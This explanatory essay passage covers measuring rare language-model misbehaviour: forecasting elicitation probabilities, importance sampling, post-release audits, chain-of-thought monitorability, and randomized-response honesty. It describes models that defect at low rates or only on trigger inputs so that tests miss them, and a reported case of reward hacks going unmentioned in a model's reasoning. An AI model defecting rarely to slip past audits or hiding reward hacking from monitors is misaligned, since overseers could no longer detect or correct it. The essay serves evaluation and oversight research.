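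(1/n) × [variance of pᵢ + (average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))/K]

More repeats shrink the last term but don't change the variance of pᵢ. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) makes this point about its own safety tests. For the model that misbehaves only on certain prompts, every pᵢ is 0 or 1, so the last term is already zero and more repeats don't reduce it.

Real models fall between these extremes, even when nobody suspects them of hiding anything. Angell's team had another model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models being tested. The rewording often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst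 of the 25 versions. Picking the worst version exaggerates the typical effect, but a user who happens to use that wording still has an estimated 19% chance of getting a harmful answer.

Repeating a prompt does help once an evaluator knows which prompts are worrying. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each one once, always using the most likely token. When Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Repeats also help after an incident. If the exact prompt produces the same behaviour every time, the evaluator has found a fixed response and can look for what triggers it.

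This argument fails if the tests never include the dangerous inputs. A model with a fixed response to an input that occurs only in real use would pass any number of tests.

Developers also cannot assume that models are unable to randomize, because *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* (2026) found that newer models can keep close to a low target rate when instructed to.

Even if all the premises were true, the argument would cover only deliberate misbehaviour. The software that samples a model's tokens occasionally produces unlikely answers, whether or not the model can give them at a rate it chooses. Most methods for measuring rare behaviour were designed for such accidents.

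### Measuring what hasn't happened yet

An evaluator can sometimes estimate the probability of a rare event without waiting for it to happen. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the prompt produces a given behaviour. When the behaviour is a specific answer, the researchers can compute this probability from the model's token probabilities, even if it is as low as one in a million.

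Most of the danger often comes from a few prompts with unusually high elicitation probabilities, and a larger deployment will include worse ones. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Jones's team found that Q(n) grows in a regular way, roughly following

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants fitted to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set. Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third again with each further factor of ten, it reaches 2.67 and then 1.78. The worst prompt in 100,000 should then produce the behaviour about one time in 60, although nothing in the tests came close to that.

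The researchers tried this on Anthropic's 2024 Claude models, with prompts that sought instructions for making dangerous substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That margin is wide, but 900 clean tests alone would not have shown how bad the worst prompt might be.

They also found that the total risk can be high even when no single prompt is likely to produce a harmful answer. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing one, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%.

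The forecasts assume that real prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues didn't study what happens when they don't, and their largest forecasts covered only about a thousand times as many prompts as the tests. The method seems poorly suited to a model with a fixed response to an unusual input. The probability of eliciting that response could be near 0 on every tested prompt and 1 on an untested prompt, with no trend to extrapolate.

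Angell's team used a different method, *importance sampling*, to estimate the chance of a harmful answer to a particular prompt. They altered the network's internal activity to make an unsafe version of the model, collected its answers, and weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. If the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer half the time and the original gives it once in 10,000, each occurrence gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. In 500 samples from the unsafe version, the answer turns up about 250 times, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002/500, or 0.0001, which matches the original model's rate. Sampling the original model 500 times would have a 5% chance of producing the answer at least once.

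In their tests, this method matched ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the model's weights, and they tried it only on fairly small models that answer without reasoning first. It also needs a program to recognize harmful answers, and Angell's team warn that a capable enough model might produce harm that the program misses.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that finding one failure doesn't show how often that failure occurs. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tested methods for collecting realistic examples of rare behaviours, and none was both efficient and able to produce examples representative of how the behaviour normally appears.

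### Watching the model after release

Rarity protects a model much less once testing continues after release. Suppose overseers audit a random 10% of real work and an audit detects half of the defections it covers. Each defection then has a probability c of 5% of being caught. The average number that go undetected before the first catch is

(1 − c)/c = 19

The defection rate doesn't appear in this formula. A model that defects on one task in 10,000 takes longer to catch than one that defects on one in 100, but it gets away with the same number of defections. Tests before release, by contrast, will probably never catch a model with a low enough rate. This comparison assumes that the audits continue and that operators withdraw the model after the first catch. Nineteen defections could also be far too many if one does irreversible damage, so audits after release can't replace testing before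 release.

Jones's team suggest continuing to forecast after release by tracking the highest elicitation probability in live traffic and using it to estimate how much longer a deployment can run at low risk. Live traffic contains the inputs people really use, so using it reduces the problem of unrepresentative tests.

### Reading the reasoning

A model's written reasoning can reveal that it intends to misbehave even if it never does so during a test. This makes written reasoning one of the few sources of evidence that don't depend on how rare the misbehaviour is. However, Esakkiraja and colleagues found that reasoning sometimes justifies a decision the model has already made.

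In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) describe the ability to monitor models as a core pillar of OpenAI's safety cases, its evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. But they expect reasoning to become harder to monitor as models improve. They studied how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they can control what that reasoning contains. Better base models and some design changes improved the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could improve the second. The researchers acknowledge that both are indirect measures of monitorability.

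The design of new models has caused similar concern. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) reported fears that Astra was a step towards models whose reasoning people can't read. OpenAI's chief scientist responded that the company was committed to keeping it interpretable.

Training can also damage this evidence by accident. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small training run that put pressure on a model's written reasoning. The model did not mention 11.2% of its *reward hacks* (ways of scoring well without properly doing the task) early in training, and 36.4% by the end. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have seen fewer mentions of hacking, even though signs of hacking in the solutions had become more common.

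### What does honesty require?

A model that always tells the truth doesn't need randomness to do so. In the inspection game, a worker needs a random draw to cheat on one task in twenty, but not to comply every time. The wording of an honest model's answers may vary between conversations, but whether they are true doesn't depend on chance or on the odds that someone will check. Being bad at randomizing therefore doesn't hurt an honest model here, and being predictable is an advantage, because its behaviour in tests is then a good guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

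Keeping a secret honestly doesn't usually require randomness either. A model asked whether a company plans layoffs can decline to answer without lying. If it declines whether or not layoffs are planned, rather than only when they are, its refusal doesn't reveal the answer.

Randomness matters when someone has promised a random choice. If ten people apply for one place and a model says it will draw lots, each applicant should have a 10% chance. If the model picks number 7 nearly every time and calls the draw fair, it misleads the other nine, even if the claim is sincere. It can avoid this by using a randomizer or by saying that it chose the number itself. The same applies when a model reports the roll of an imaginary die.

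Some surveys also make honest answers partly random. *Randomized Response* (Warner, 1965) describes a method for asking people embarrassing questions without learning any individual's secret. Suppose a researcher wants to know how many of 1,000 people have cheated on their taxes. Each person privately spins a pointer that lands on "cheated" with probability p = 75% and on "never cheated" otherwise, then says only whether the pointer matches the truth about them.

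If 200 of the 1,000 have cheated, about 150 of them will say yes. So will about 200 of the 800 who never cheated, because the pointer lands on "never cheated" a quarter of the time. That makes 350 yeses, or 35%. The researcher can work backwards with

share who cheated = (p − 1 + share of yeses)/(2p − 1)

which gives (0.75 − 1 + 0.35)/0.5 = 20%. Everyone has told the truth, yet a person who said yes is still more likely than not to be innocent, since only 150 of the 350 had cheated. Privacy has a price in precision. When half the population belongs to the group in question, Warner's method with p at 75% needs about 400 people to match a direct survey of 100 who all answer truthfully. With p at 50%, the answers would reveal nothing at all.

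The method fails if respondents only imagine the spin and have a step response. They would then always imagine the pointer landing on "cheated", so the 200 cheats would say yes and everyone else would say no. Each yes would reveal that the respondent had cheated, and the formula would give the share of cheats as −10%. A real pointer prevents this, as would a randomizer for a language model. Some surveys use facts that the researcher doesn't know as their source of randomness. *Randomized response*, from the German research ethics centre DRZE, describes a doping survey in which people automatically answered yes if their mother was born between January and April.
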